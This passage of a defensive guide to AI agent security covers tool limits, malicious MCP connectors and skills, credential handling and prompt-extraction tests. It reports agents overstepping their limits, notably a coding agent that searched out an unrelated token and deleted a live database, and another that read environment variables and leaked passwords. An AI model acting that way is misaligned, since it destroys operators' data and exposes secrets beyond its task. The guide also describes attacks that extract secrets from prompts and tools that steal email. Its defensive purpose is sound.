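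Rules also do not prevent harm that an agent can do within its permissions. A customer who lies about a broken plate can get £35, and the agent can refund the wrong item without breaking a limit. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to prefer one product among several valid choices. Rules on tool calls do not detect a misleading summary or a false promise in a reply that the agent is allowed to send.

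Information can also escape through a side channel, which is anything an outsider can observe besides the message itself. For example, if the agent replies to a ticket only when a certain person is a customer, an outsider can tell whether that person is a customer by whether a reply arrives. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels in CaMeL itself, one of which uses errors that an attacker can trigger. FIDES doesn't cover leaks through timing or the order of tool calls. A shop that holds names and addresses can probably accept leaking one yes-or-no answer at a time, but a clinic might not, because even whether someone is a patient is private.

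### What a small team can build now

A small organisation can get much of this protection by giving its agent narrower tools. The main technique is to remove choices from the model instead of checking them afterwards. If the reply tool has no recipient field, planted text can't make the model fill one in.

| Task | Tool that leaves too much to the model | Narrower tool | What the program fills in |
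|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | `find_orders(customer)` | `orders_for_this_ticket()` | The sender's address, from the helpdesk |
| Answer a ticket | `send_email(to, copy, text)` | `reply(text)` | The recipient, with no copies |
| Refund an item | `refund(order, amount)` | `refund(item)` | The order and the price paid |

The harness has to give these programs the number of the ticket the agent is working on. If the model supplies the number, it can supply someone else's. The refund program must also check that the item belongs to one of the sender's orders, and then apply the cap.

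Spending caps can fail in ways that a single trial won't reveal. If an agent is limited to ten refunds a day and has made nine, two requests that arrive together may both be checked against the count of nine, and both may go through. The program should reserve each refund in its count before it contacts the payment service. If the service doesn't answer, the money may already have been sent, so the program should keep the reservation and ask a person to check, because retrying automatically could pay the customer twice.

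Some agents need to choose who receives an email, for example when sending reports to different members of staff. An allowlist, a fixed list of permitted recipients, suits this case. It should contain exact addresses and apply to the Cc and Bcc fields too, and the agent must not be able to edit it. The allowlist covers only email, so an agent that can open web pages needs separate limits on its network access.

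A small team can also separate reading from acting without building FIDES. The invoice firm can use a script to check the output of a model with no tools. The same arrangement works for tickets if the model returns only an item number and a category from a fixed list. The script or a second model then acts on those values alone. The separation fails if the second model also reads a free-text summary from the first, because the summary can contain planted instructions. A person can read the summary instead. This design handles unusual tickets badly, so the script should send anything in the "something else" category to staff.

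### What products and standards supply

Some products offer similar checks, although most still need a developer. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a gateway that checks each tool call outside the agent's code. A user can describe a rule in ordinary English, and the service converts it into Cedar, a language for access rules. In one AWS example, only users with a certain role may make refunds, and only below $200. Someone still has to test the converted rule, since it may not capture what the user meant.

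According to AWS's documentation, the only context these rules can use is the tool's input. A rule can therefore check that a refund is for $150, but not whether that figure came from the order record or the customer's message. The $200 rule would also allow any number of $199 refunds. AWS has since added rate limits and rules on sequences of actions, which it describes in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*.

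Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that labels pass automatically through tool calls, but developers still have to decide which sources to trust. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a free alternative that takes about ten lines of code to connect. Users can set rules through forms, including rules on sequences of calls. The paper reports no attack success rates, and someone has to run the server that makes the decisions.

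Other tools, including Google's Gemini API and Docker's *Hooks*, let a developer's own script approve or refuse a call. The protection depends entirely on the script. A sample script from Google blocks any command that contains one well-known instruction for deleting files, but there are many other ways to delete files. A script that allows only a short list of commands would be safer.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is one of two projects that aim to make such checks work across different agents. It defines eight points at which software can check an agent, including before and after each tool call. At each point, a rule can allow the action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it. The same rules can work in different agent frameworks, but they rely on the harness for their facts, so a rule can't take account of an earlier action that the harness failed to report.

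The other project is the Agent Control Standard, which its creators donated to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). It defines where an agent platform should let outside software intervene. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* says a check can allow, deny or modify an action before it takes effect. However, the roadmap in a public copy of *Agent Control Standard* starts with a preview and doesn't add denying or modifying actions over MCP until version 3.

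The standard is mainly for companies that build agent platforms, and a shop can't install it as a finished product. A shop choosing a supplier should ask whether the platform can enforce the shop's refund limits, then repeat the bookkeeper's two trial refunds in a test account.

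## Third-party tools, connectors and skills

The shop's reply program fixes the recipient of every message, but customers' emails could still leak if the software that passes messages to the mail service is malicious. A reference monitor checks the calls an agent makes, but it can't check what a third-party component does with them afterwards. An organisation therefore has to decide which outside components to trust, and reconsider when they change.

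### What an organisation takes on

A package is a bundle of code from a public registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript software. Installing one often installs other packages it depends on. A connector links the agent to a service such as a helpdesk, usually through an MCP server, a program that offers the agent a set of tools. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts.

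Any code in these components runs with access the organisation already has. When a harness starts an MCP server on a laptop, the server normally has the same file access as the logged-in user. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, point out that the usual approval prompt doesn't change this. The user approves a tool call with particular arguments, but the server can still open any file the user could open. A connector that runs on its supplier's machines can't open those files, but it receives any data and keys the agent sends it.

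The organisation also takes on text, such as the description and argument list that an MCP server supplies for each tool. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) explains that an agent first sees a short description of a skill and loads the full instructions if they seem useful for the task. This text can mislead an agent even if the component contains no code. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that a tool can return further instructions with its results.

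A skill has the same authority as the agent using it, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A malicious skill can therefore act through any account the agent is logged in to.

### Four ways a component can fail

| Failure | What happens | What is most likely to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious from the start | The author publishes it in order to steal something | Knowing the author; reading the instructions before installing |
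| Altered after approval | An update or a new owner makes a harmless component harmful | Pinning the version; comparing each update |
| Look-alike name | A stranger's component passes for a well-known one | Following the link in the real service's documentation |
| Honest but vulnerable | A mistake in the code lets an attacker misuse it | Security updates; limits on the files and accounts it can reach |

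One component can fail in several of these ways, as a case from September 2025 shows.

### The email connector that copied every message

Postmark, which sends email for other companies' software, keeps an official connector for agents on GitHub. A developer with no link to Postmark copied that connector and published it on npm under the same name, `postmark-mcp`. Version 1.0.16 of the npm package added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

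The postmark-mcp package turned malicious about two days after it was first published. The timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September and puts total downloads at 1,643. The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, presents the case as a warning that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Postmark says that the impersonator built trust over 15 versions, but this too took only about two days.

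Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, based on a guess that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The number of stolen emails is unknown.

The shop's fixed recipient would not have prevented the theft, because the connector added the extra address after any check in the harness. Restricting the connector's network access to Postmark would not have prevented it either, since Postmark's service delivered the copies. Checking Postmark's documentation would have prevented it, because Postmark had never published its connector on npm. Anyone who had pinned an early version would also have avoided the change.

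### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is its public marketplace for skills. In early February Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. Many posed as cryptocurrency or YouTube tools. Another 17 claimed to connect agents to Google services such as Gmail and Calendar, and 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's.

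The campaign's skills included instructions for users to first install a "prerequisite", which was a program that stole passwords and other data from the computer, so the theft didn't depend on deceiving a model. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found the same trick in 607 (86.3%) of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub, and describes most of the sample as familiar malware in a new setting. Refusing any skill that requires a download from an unfamiliar source would therefore have stopped most of these attacks.

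Other malicious skills were harder to notice. Koi found two that did what they advertised but had a backdoor hidden among hundreds of lines of working code. A supposed weather tool sent the agent's stored keys to a stranger.

By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from about 12% to under 8% because the marketplace had grown faster.

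### Flaws in honest MCP servers

In an October 2026 study, Huang and colleagues looked for servers that could expose files unrelated to their job. One was Anthropic's own server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server was meant to work within one project's folder. But an attacker who influenced the agent's requests, perhaps through text planted in a document, could make the server return the contents of a file from elsewhere on the machine, which might include passwords or keys.

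The researchers define this kind of flaw by comparing two sets:

`Reach(t) ⊄ B(t)`

A tool is flawed if an attacker can influence its arguments to make it read or change anything beyond what its description and setup justify.

The team catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and classified 4,806 that ran locally. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could handle files, though that was not their main purpose. Many such servers have good reasons to save files, so the team treated this only as a reason to look closer. For selected servers, they planted fake credentials outside the tool's proper area and tested whether the tool would return them. They confirmed 150 vulnerable cases, and their reports to developers led to 13 security advisories, including two recorded vulnerabilities in Anthropic's server.

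The researchers included only cases in which a sandbox stopped the leak and let the tool do its normal work, so its success in all 150 cases doesn't show that a sandbox would contain every such flaw.

### How common the problem is

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for *Context Matters*, the broadest survey of skills. Automated scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they examined, depending on the scanner and the marketplace.

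To find out how many alerts were justified, the team drew a random sample of 3,000 skills that two scanners had both rated as serious risks. They excluded ClawHub's skills, which had no surrounding GitHub project to examine. They could retrieve 2,887 of the sampled skills, and used a language model to judge whether each made sense within its project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two people also checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them harmless.

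That percentage applies only to flagged skills, not to all skills. The method can also miss an attacker who builds a convincing project around a harmful skill. Still, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), another survey, suggests a low rate. It started from 98,380 skills and confirmed 157, about 0.16%, as malicious by their behaviour. One actor was behind 54.1% of the activity, and the platforms removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

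These rates are far below Koi's 12% for ClawHub. The methods differ, and a few large campaigns can also fill one marketplace with malicious skills while others stay fairly clean. A small organisation should therefore give more weight to where a skill comes from than to any overall rate.

No comparable rate exists for MCP servers. Huang and colleagues chose which servers to test, so their 150 cases can't provide one. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 24 validated vulnerabilities, 14 of them rated critical. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 53 across 45 servers by searching public vulnerability records and the pages of 100 projects. These lists show that the flaws can be serious, but they include only flaws that people have found and reported.

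### Scanning or known provenance

Marketplaces now scan skills automatically, but the results are hard to use. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 140 skills. It caught 73 of the 80 malicious ones but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. Suppose that 10 skills in a marketplace of 1,000 were malicious. At those rates, the scanner would flag about:

`10 × 73/80 ≈ 9 malicious skills`

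`990 × 33/60 ≈ 545 harmless skills`

Fewer than 2% of its warnings would concern a malicious skill. Someone who saw this many false alarms would probably start to ignore them.

Scanners also miss skills that deserve a closer look. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two people with security experience review 180 ClawHub skills. The three scanners that ClawHub used caught 22%, 25% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers flagged. The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, so many of the missed skills may not have been malicious. The sample came from just 276 skills that the researchers could match exactly to archived files, so the rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

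Scanners often disagree, which limits the benefit of using several. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four scanners' reports on 386 skills and found that 79.9% of the risks were reported by only one scanner. One scanner recommended blocking a skill that passed an access token to a script, while two others raised no concern about the token. If the shop rejected a skill only when all the scanners agreed, it would reject almost nothing, but if it rejected a skill after any single warning, it would lose many useful ones.

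OpenAI recommends skills that the organisation owns, with known reviewers and dependencies, over uncurated downloads. It considers scanning helpful but no replacement for a clear record of where a component came from. The fake Postmark connector and the ClawHub look-alikes support this view, because tracing their source would have ruled them out whatever a scan found.

Checking provenance has limits too. By Koi's account, the developer of the fake connector used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Anthropic is a well-known maintainer, but its server still had flaws. The owner of a trusted address can also change. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned GitHub projects whose addresses an attacker could have taken over.

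For a small organisation, checking where a tool comes from is still the better first step. After that, a scanner's warning is a reason to investigate, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the tool is safe. Skills are simpler to deal with, because most are just written instructions that the organisation can write itself. The shop's support manager, for example, can write a page on how to handle a broken plate instead of using a stranger's.

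### A review that one person can do

The following steps should be manageable for a small organisation with only a few components.

1. **Establish who maintains it.** Start from the service's own documentation and follow its link, instead of searching a registry. Look for a named organisation, recent updates and a way to report security problems.
2. **Pin the version.** Install an exact version, turn off automatic updates and fix the versions of any packages it depends on. Save a copy of a skill's whole folder, since some marketplaces fetch skills from the author's GitHub page.
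3. **Read the tool descriptions.** Open the full text that the model will receive. Reject anything that tells the agent to do work unrelated to the tool, or asks someone to run an unfamiliar program.
4. **List the permissions.** Write down what each tool can read, change or contact, and what its key allows. Turn off the tools the agent doesn't need, then repeat the combination test from the threat model.
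5. **Compare each update.** Before installing it, compare the new files, tool descriptions and arguments with the saved ones.
6. **Know how to remove it.** Record every machine that has the component and how to cancel its keys. Try the removal once before relying on it.

Popularity is weak evidence in the first step. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's 65,175 skills had neither a star nor a comment. OSV, a free public database, lists known vulnerabilities and malicious packages, but only after someone reports them. Its record for the fake connector, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days after the malicious version did.

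Comparing an update with the previous version takes less skill than reading a whole program, because free tools highlight the changed lines. In the Postmark case, one of those lines contained an unfamiliar email address, which a careful office manager could have questioned. The comparison should use the files the registry delivers, since the code on a project's GitHub page may be different.

The shop can't pin a connector this way if it runs on the supplier's machines, because the supplier can change it at any time. The shop can save the tool list and compare it regularly, but this wouldn't reveal a hidden change like the one in `postmark-mcp`. The shop should also ask whether the supplier intends to keep the service running. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet for MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 193 of 464 were gone three days later.

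Deleting a component from a list does not remove the copies already installed. Snyk noted that copies of `postmark-mcp` kept running after the package was removed from npm. Affected users had to uninstall it on every machine, replace any keys or passwords that had passed through it, and search their email logs for the extra address.

The shop can record the results of the review in a spreadsheet with a row for each component and columns for its version, its owner and the date of the last check. The spreadsheet is a small-scale form of the approved list of tools and versions that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

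### When a read-only connector gains a write action

Suppose the shop approves a connector that can only look up orders. If a hostile ticket misleads the agent, the connector might return the wrong record, but it can't alter one. If an update then adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, the same ticket might lead the agent to redirect a customer's parcel to a stranger.

The shop's earlier approval depended on the connector being unable to change anything, so it doesn't cover the new tool. But the agent may be able to use the tool without anyone at the shop doing anything, because many harnesses fetch a server's current list of tools when they connect and put whatever it returns into the context.

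OpenAI advises blocking newly added actions until the responsible person has reviewed them. The safest way to do this is to approve individual tools instead of the whole connector, so that new ones stay off by default. A read-only key gives further protection if the service enforces the read-only limit.

Changes to an existing tool can be just as important. For example, a search tool that gains an option to email its results can now send data out under the same name. The shop therefore needs to compare each tool's arguments as well as its name, and recalculate the maximum completed effect if either has changed.

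### Updating pinned versions

Pinning a tool to a fixed version blocks malicious updates, but it also blocks security fixes. This became a bigger problem in 2026, when the number of recorded software vulnerabilities rose sharply, although attackers are known to exploit only a small share of them.

Someone needs to watch for security notices about each pinned version. Many projects send these by email, and free tools can check installed packages against public records of known flaws. Most notices won't be urgent. The first to deal with are about flaws that attackers are already using, or that a stranger could exploit through something the agent reads.

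Routine updates and security fixes need different timetables. Waiting two weeks before installing a routine update gives others time to find problems in it. The malicious Postmark version was available for about eight days, so a one-week delay might have ended just too soon. A delay helps only if someone else finds the problem before it ends, so the shop should still compare the files.

Security fixes shouldn't wait that long, because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. The shop should compare the files as soon as a fix comes out, try the new version on a few made-up tickets, and then pin it. The Cyber Essentials limit of 14 days for critical updates is a reasonable maximum. If attackers are already using the flaw, the shop should turn the component off until it has installed the fix.

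## Credentials and agent identity

The shop's connectors and narrow tools still need credentials to reach the services behind them. A credential may be a password, a token or an API key, which is a long string that a program sends with each request. Most keys and tokens work for whoever presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, points out that such an API key doesn't prove who is calling. The shop therefore has to control where each key goes and limit what someone could do with a stolen one.

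### The life of a key

A key goes through the same stages whether a script or an agent uses it. For the shop's payment key, those stages might look like this.

| Stage | What the shop does | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The bookkeeper creates a key for refunds only, if the service offers one | Reusing the owner's unrestricted key |
| Storage | The refund program keeps it where the agent can't read it | Pasting it into the agent's instructions |
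| Use | The refund program adds it to each approved request | Giving it to the model to put in the tool call |
| Logging | The log names the key and describes the refund | The log saves the whole request, including the key |
| Expiry | The key stops working after 90 days | The key never expires |
| Revocation | The bookkeeper cancels it at the payment service, then checks that the service refuses it | Deleting the copy on the laptop |

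A key works until it expires or the service that issued it cancels it. Deleting a file that contains the key doesn't cancel it, so a copy in an old email or a backup still works. The shop can't cancel a key it has forgotten about, so it needs a list of what each key allows and which program uses it. The list should not contain the keys themselves.

### Keys in the prompt

An ordinary program can hold a key in memory and send it only to the service it belongs to, but if a key is in an agent's context, the model can repeat it in a reply or copy it into a tool call. To get a tool working quickly, some developers still write keys into the standing instructions and tell the model to keep them secret.

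In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can keep such secrets. They put three made-up secrets, including an authentication token, in a model's instructions. An attacking model then tried to extract the secrets in conversation, making ten attempts per round and revising its attempts after seeing the replies.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked all three secrets when the suppliers' default safeguards were the only defence. Gemini and GPT did so within 100 attempts. Claude took longer, and its worst leak came after about 3,000 attempts.

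The researchers then tried several defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off. When they told the model never to reveal credentials, the attacker still caused a critical leak in round 49. Among the single defences that failed, stating the security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions lasted longest, failing in round 277.

A check in ordinary application code did much better. It blocked any reply that repeated part of the instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but it also describes six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000. The lower figure may apply to each of the two arrangements tested, the check alone and every defence combined.

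This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers detected leaks in much the same way as the check did, by looking for exact text. If the model had revealed a secret in an altered form, both the check and the scoring could have missed it. The check also covered only replies to the user, whereas an agent might put a key in an email or a web request.

The researchers conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one of their results doesn't quite fit. When they combined every defence except the check, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something. The worst of these scored 0.10, and a single secret would have scored at least 0.30, so none of the 23 revealed a secret. Combining defences may therefore help more than the paper's summary suggests. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tests of such defences, but their advice to keep secrets out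 of prompts where possible doesn't depend on which defence did best, because a model can't repeat a key it never receives.

### Keys in files, logs and published code

An agent that can open files can still expose keys that were kept out of its instructions. A conventional program usually reads a setting by name, but an agent may open the whole configuration file to find it, which brings every password in the file into its context. The harness normally resends the context to the model's supplier at each step, so the supplier receives those passwords several times during one task.

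*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from November in which a coding assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. When it couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, it collected the computer's environment variables, which often include keys. The assistant admitted the leaks, but a model's account of its past actions can be wrong, so the harness's log of the files it opened would be better evidence.

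An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping keys in a separate file from ordinary settings and blocking the agent's access to the key file. The operating system or the harness has to enforce the block, rather than an instruction to the model. A sample file with setting names and made-up values gives a coding agent most of what it needs.

Keys also collect in logs. A log of an agent's work is useful only if it includes tool calls and results, but either may contain a key. The harness can replace keys with a label before it saves the log. This works for keys the organisation has listed, but not for a password that a customer puts in a ticket, so the organisation also needs to limit access to the logs.

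Coding agents can also save keys in files that developers later publish. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before it runs certain commands, and the user can tell it not to ask again. It then saves the approved command in a settings file, including any password in it. A developer who publishes the project on GitHub may publish that file too.

The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials across 1,994 public GitHub projects, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) breaks the total into 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and 1,160 in shared settings, older versions of projects and saved conversations with agents, but these add up to only 2,282. The Hacker News gives 1,122 as the number of copies of the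 local settings file, not the number of secrets.

Neither report shows how common the problem is, because calculating a rate would require knowing how many projects use Claude Code, including private ones. The same applies to a larger leak that Deep and colleagues mention, in which Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million API tokens.

Anyone who finds a published key should revoke it before deleting it from the file. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project, so the key can remain visible in the history after it is deleted from the current version, and a stranger may already have copied it.

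### Remedies in order of effort

The agent gets its own account on each service, with only the access its job needs. The logs then show which actions were the agent's, and staff can cancel its access without locking anyone else out. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity, according to Enterprise Security Tech. Some services charge for each account, which may tempt a small firm to share one, but an extra account usually costs little compared with the work of finding out who did what after an accident. A separate account doesn't help if the agent can find and use other people's credentials.

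**Narrow scopes.** A scope is a permission attached to a key, such as reading mail but not sending it. A key can also be limited to one project or mailbox. Both limits matter because a key that works in only one project may still be able to delete everything there, and a read-only key may still open every customer's record. NIST warns that replacing old keys with modern tokens doesn't by itself solve this, since organisations often give tokens broad permissions too.

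**Testing and live work need separate keys.** If the test key can't reach live data, an agent that confuses the two environments gets an error message instead of deleting something important. The live key must also be out of the agent's reach during tests. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) relays an example from the head of a company that sells protection for machine credentials. Someone asked an agent to create a sample database. It found a key to a remote server, copied real personal data and put it in a test database that the whole team could open. The company head doesn't identify the organisation, so the case is hard to check, but this kind of failure needs no attacker or unusual behaviour, because the agent was doing what it was asked to do and had access it didn't need for the task.

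A **secrets manager** is a protected store that releases a key to an approved program when the program needs it. It keeps keys out of project folders, records who asked for them and lets staff replace a key in one place. Many cloud hosts and some password managers offer one. The store can't protect a key after releasing it. If the harness requests a key and saves it as a variable on the computer, an agent that can run commands may be able to read it. The program also needs a way to prove its identity to the store, and if it uses a password in a file, the agent may be able to use that password too.

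**A broker.** A broker is a program that holds the key and makes the request on the agent's behalf, so neither the model nor the tools it controls receive the key. The shop's refund program becomes a broker if the payment key is available only there:

```
agent asks:       refund("plate")
refund program:   checks the order and the limits
refund program:   adds the payment key and sends the request
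payment service:  returns the money
refund program:   tells the agent "done" or "refused"
```

The broker has to run under a different account or on a different machine from the agent, which might otherwise read the key from the broker's files. It should send the key only to the payment service's fixed address, so that the agent can't have it sent elsewhere. It should also write a short result for the agent instead of passing on the service's response, since an error message may repeat parts of the request, including the key. The refund limits are still necessary, because a broker that forwards every request from the agent keeps the key secret but doesn't limit its use.

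More elaborate designs separate these jobs further. In a response to NIST, Project Navi proposed running an untrusted coding agent, the broker and the program that carries out privileged actions in separate containers, which are isolated environments for running software. Finished products also exist, though most seem to be for larger organisations. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* listed 16 identity and permission tools in November 2026, of which two were open source or had an open-source edition. A shop with a single payment key can get the main benefit by writing a short program of its own.

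**Short-lived tokens.** These reduce the time for which a stolen credential works. If someone copies a credential at a random point in its life, the average time left is:

`average time left = lifetime ÷ 2`

A credential stolen at a random point in its lifetime stays valid, on average, for half that lifetime, which is 45 days for a 90-day key but 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Short lifetimes protect well against someone using a key found in an old log or a published file, but much less against an agent that misuses a live token during its task.

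A small firm usually gets such tokens through OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access. When a member of staff connects the agent to the firm's calendar, for example, the harness sends them to the calendar service's own login page. They log in there, then review and approve the permissions the agent requests. The service then gives the harness an access token, often valid for about an hour, and usually a refresh token that it can exchange for new ones. The harness never receives the password. But the refresh token can last for months, so it needs as much protection as a long-lived key. If the firm cancels the refresh token, the current access token may still work until it expires.

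An addition to OAuth called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key that stays with the program. The program signs each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Another addition, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request permission for a single refund of up to £40, for example, where an ordinary scope might cover all refunds. Both work only if the service supports them.

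Workload identity removes the need for a stored key. When a program runs on a rented cloud server, the host can identify the program and issue a signed statement of its identity. Another service, configured to trust the host, exchanges the statement for a short-lived token. SPIFFE is an open standard for this kind of identity. Setting it up from scratch is too much work for most small organisations, but some cloud hosts include their own version of workload identity. The broker should have this identity, not the environment where the agent runs commands, because any command there might be able to request a token.

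### How an agent deleted PocketOS's data

The PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026, an accident with no attacker, began with a key in a file. Press accounts differ on basic facts. Smith writes that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and then looked for the backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor, the coding tool involved.

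Statements from the two companies most directly affected give a different picture. They are Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, and Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by an employee of Railway, the company that hosted the database. Both say the agent used a Railway token. Crane also makes clear that Cursor and the model came from different suppliers, as Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Their accounts agree on most of the sequence:

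1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk on Railway.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the live volume at once, without asking for confirmation.
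5. The same request made the volume's backups disappear, so the agent didn't have to look for them.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. He says nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and he would never have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to the whole account and accepts that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of scope obvious.

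The two disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane says that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that some were limited to a single workspace or project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. These limits restrict where a token works, but he doesn't describe an ordinary token that could change web addresses without also being able to delete a volume. He does say that OAuth offered more detailed permissions to outside applications. So Crane was wrong about environments if Abdelwahab is right, but his complaint about operations seems fair.

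Crane and Abdelwahab also described the backups differently, partly because they wrote at different times. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy and its customers were missing recent bookings. Abdelwahab wrote later, after Railway had recovered all the data. He says the backups only appeared to be gone, and Railway keeps separate copies at another site for disaster recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane also confirmed the recovery. The loss was temporary, but that weekend car rental companies had customers arriving to collect vehicles and no record of who they were.

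The agent had written rules against destructive actions, but they didn't prevent the deletion. Crane published the agent's explanation, which listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive Git commands that users hadn't requested. The agent composed this explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

The remedies above would have had different effects.

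| Remedy | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| A separate Railway account for the agent | Not alone, because the agent used a token that it found |
| A token limited to web addresses | Yes, if Railway had offered one |
| A token limited to staging | Yes, but it couldn't have managed the live web addresses |
| A secrets manager | Yes, if it held the only copy and the agent couldn't open it |
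| A broker | Yes, if it held the only copy and refused to delete volumes |
| A short-lived token | Probably, unless the agent had found it before it expired |

The easiest way to break the chain would have been to cancel the token when the work on web addresses was finished, or at least to keep it out of any file the agent could read. Either step would have worked despite Crane's mistake about what the token allowed. A narrower scope is a good second barrier, but it works only if the service offers the right scope and the user recognises it.

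According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the service now waits 48 hours before it permanently deletes a volume through the API, as its website already did. The delay helps even when credentials are badly set up. Railway also recommends its own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. This avoids leaving a powerful token on a developer's disk. An agent can still do damage with a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

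### Acting as itself or for a user

The shop's support agent acts under its own identity. It answers whichever tickets arrive, and no employee directs each reply, so its own account is the natural choice. An assistant that manages the finance manager's calendar acts for a user, so its access should depend on hers.

The simplest way for an agent to act for a user is to log in as that user. This is called impersonation. The service can't tell the agent from the person, so its log attributes the agent's actions to that person. If an agent logged in as the finance manager makes a wrong payment, she can't show that she didn't make it herself. NIST notes that running an agent under someone's local computer account has the same effect, even if nobody deliberately shares a password.

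Delegation keeps the two identities apart. With one OAuth extension, for example, a token can name both the user and the program acting for them:

```
user:   finance manager
actor:  calendar agent
```

The service can then record both names and apply both sets of limits. The agent's permissions should be those that the user and the agent have in common:

`delegated access = user's access ∩ agent's access`

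Suppose the finance manager may approve payments and edit her calendar, and the agent may edit calendars and book rooms. When the agent acts for her, it can only edit her calendar, because that is the only permission they share. Many services don't work this way and record only that an application connected to the user's account, so the harness should keep its own record of which agent acted and who asked it to.

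An agent that serves several people needs more care because it may have access to files that some of them should not see. Suppose the invoice firm gives an office assistant its own account with access to every folder, including salaries. A junior employee could ask it for a colleague's pay, and the file service would allow the request because the agent's account has access. This is the confused deputy problem again. The harness should use a token for the person who made the request, so that the file service applies that person's limits. Alternatively, the firm can limit the shared account to files that everyone in the firm may see.

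When one component passes work to another, the second should receive no more authority than the task requires. NIST mentions a proposed standard called Transaction Tokens, which would carry details of the original request along the chain so that permissions can shrink at each step. Until such standards are common, a firm with one agent can avoid the problem by not letting it pass work to other agents.

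Agents can also collect credentials by asking for them. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server request more information from the user during a task. NIST points out that a server could use this feature to request a password, and that the MCP standard warns against using it for sensitive information. Staff should enter passwords only on a service's own login page and never in a conversation with an agent.

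### Where the standards stand

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working on how to identify agents and control their access, but it has not yet produced a standard or a finished guide. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), asking whether a project should show existing identity standards working with agents. The consultation closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a NIST talk in November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and still calls the project "planned".

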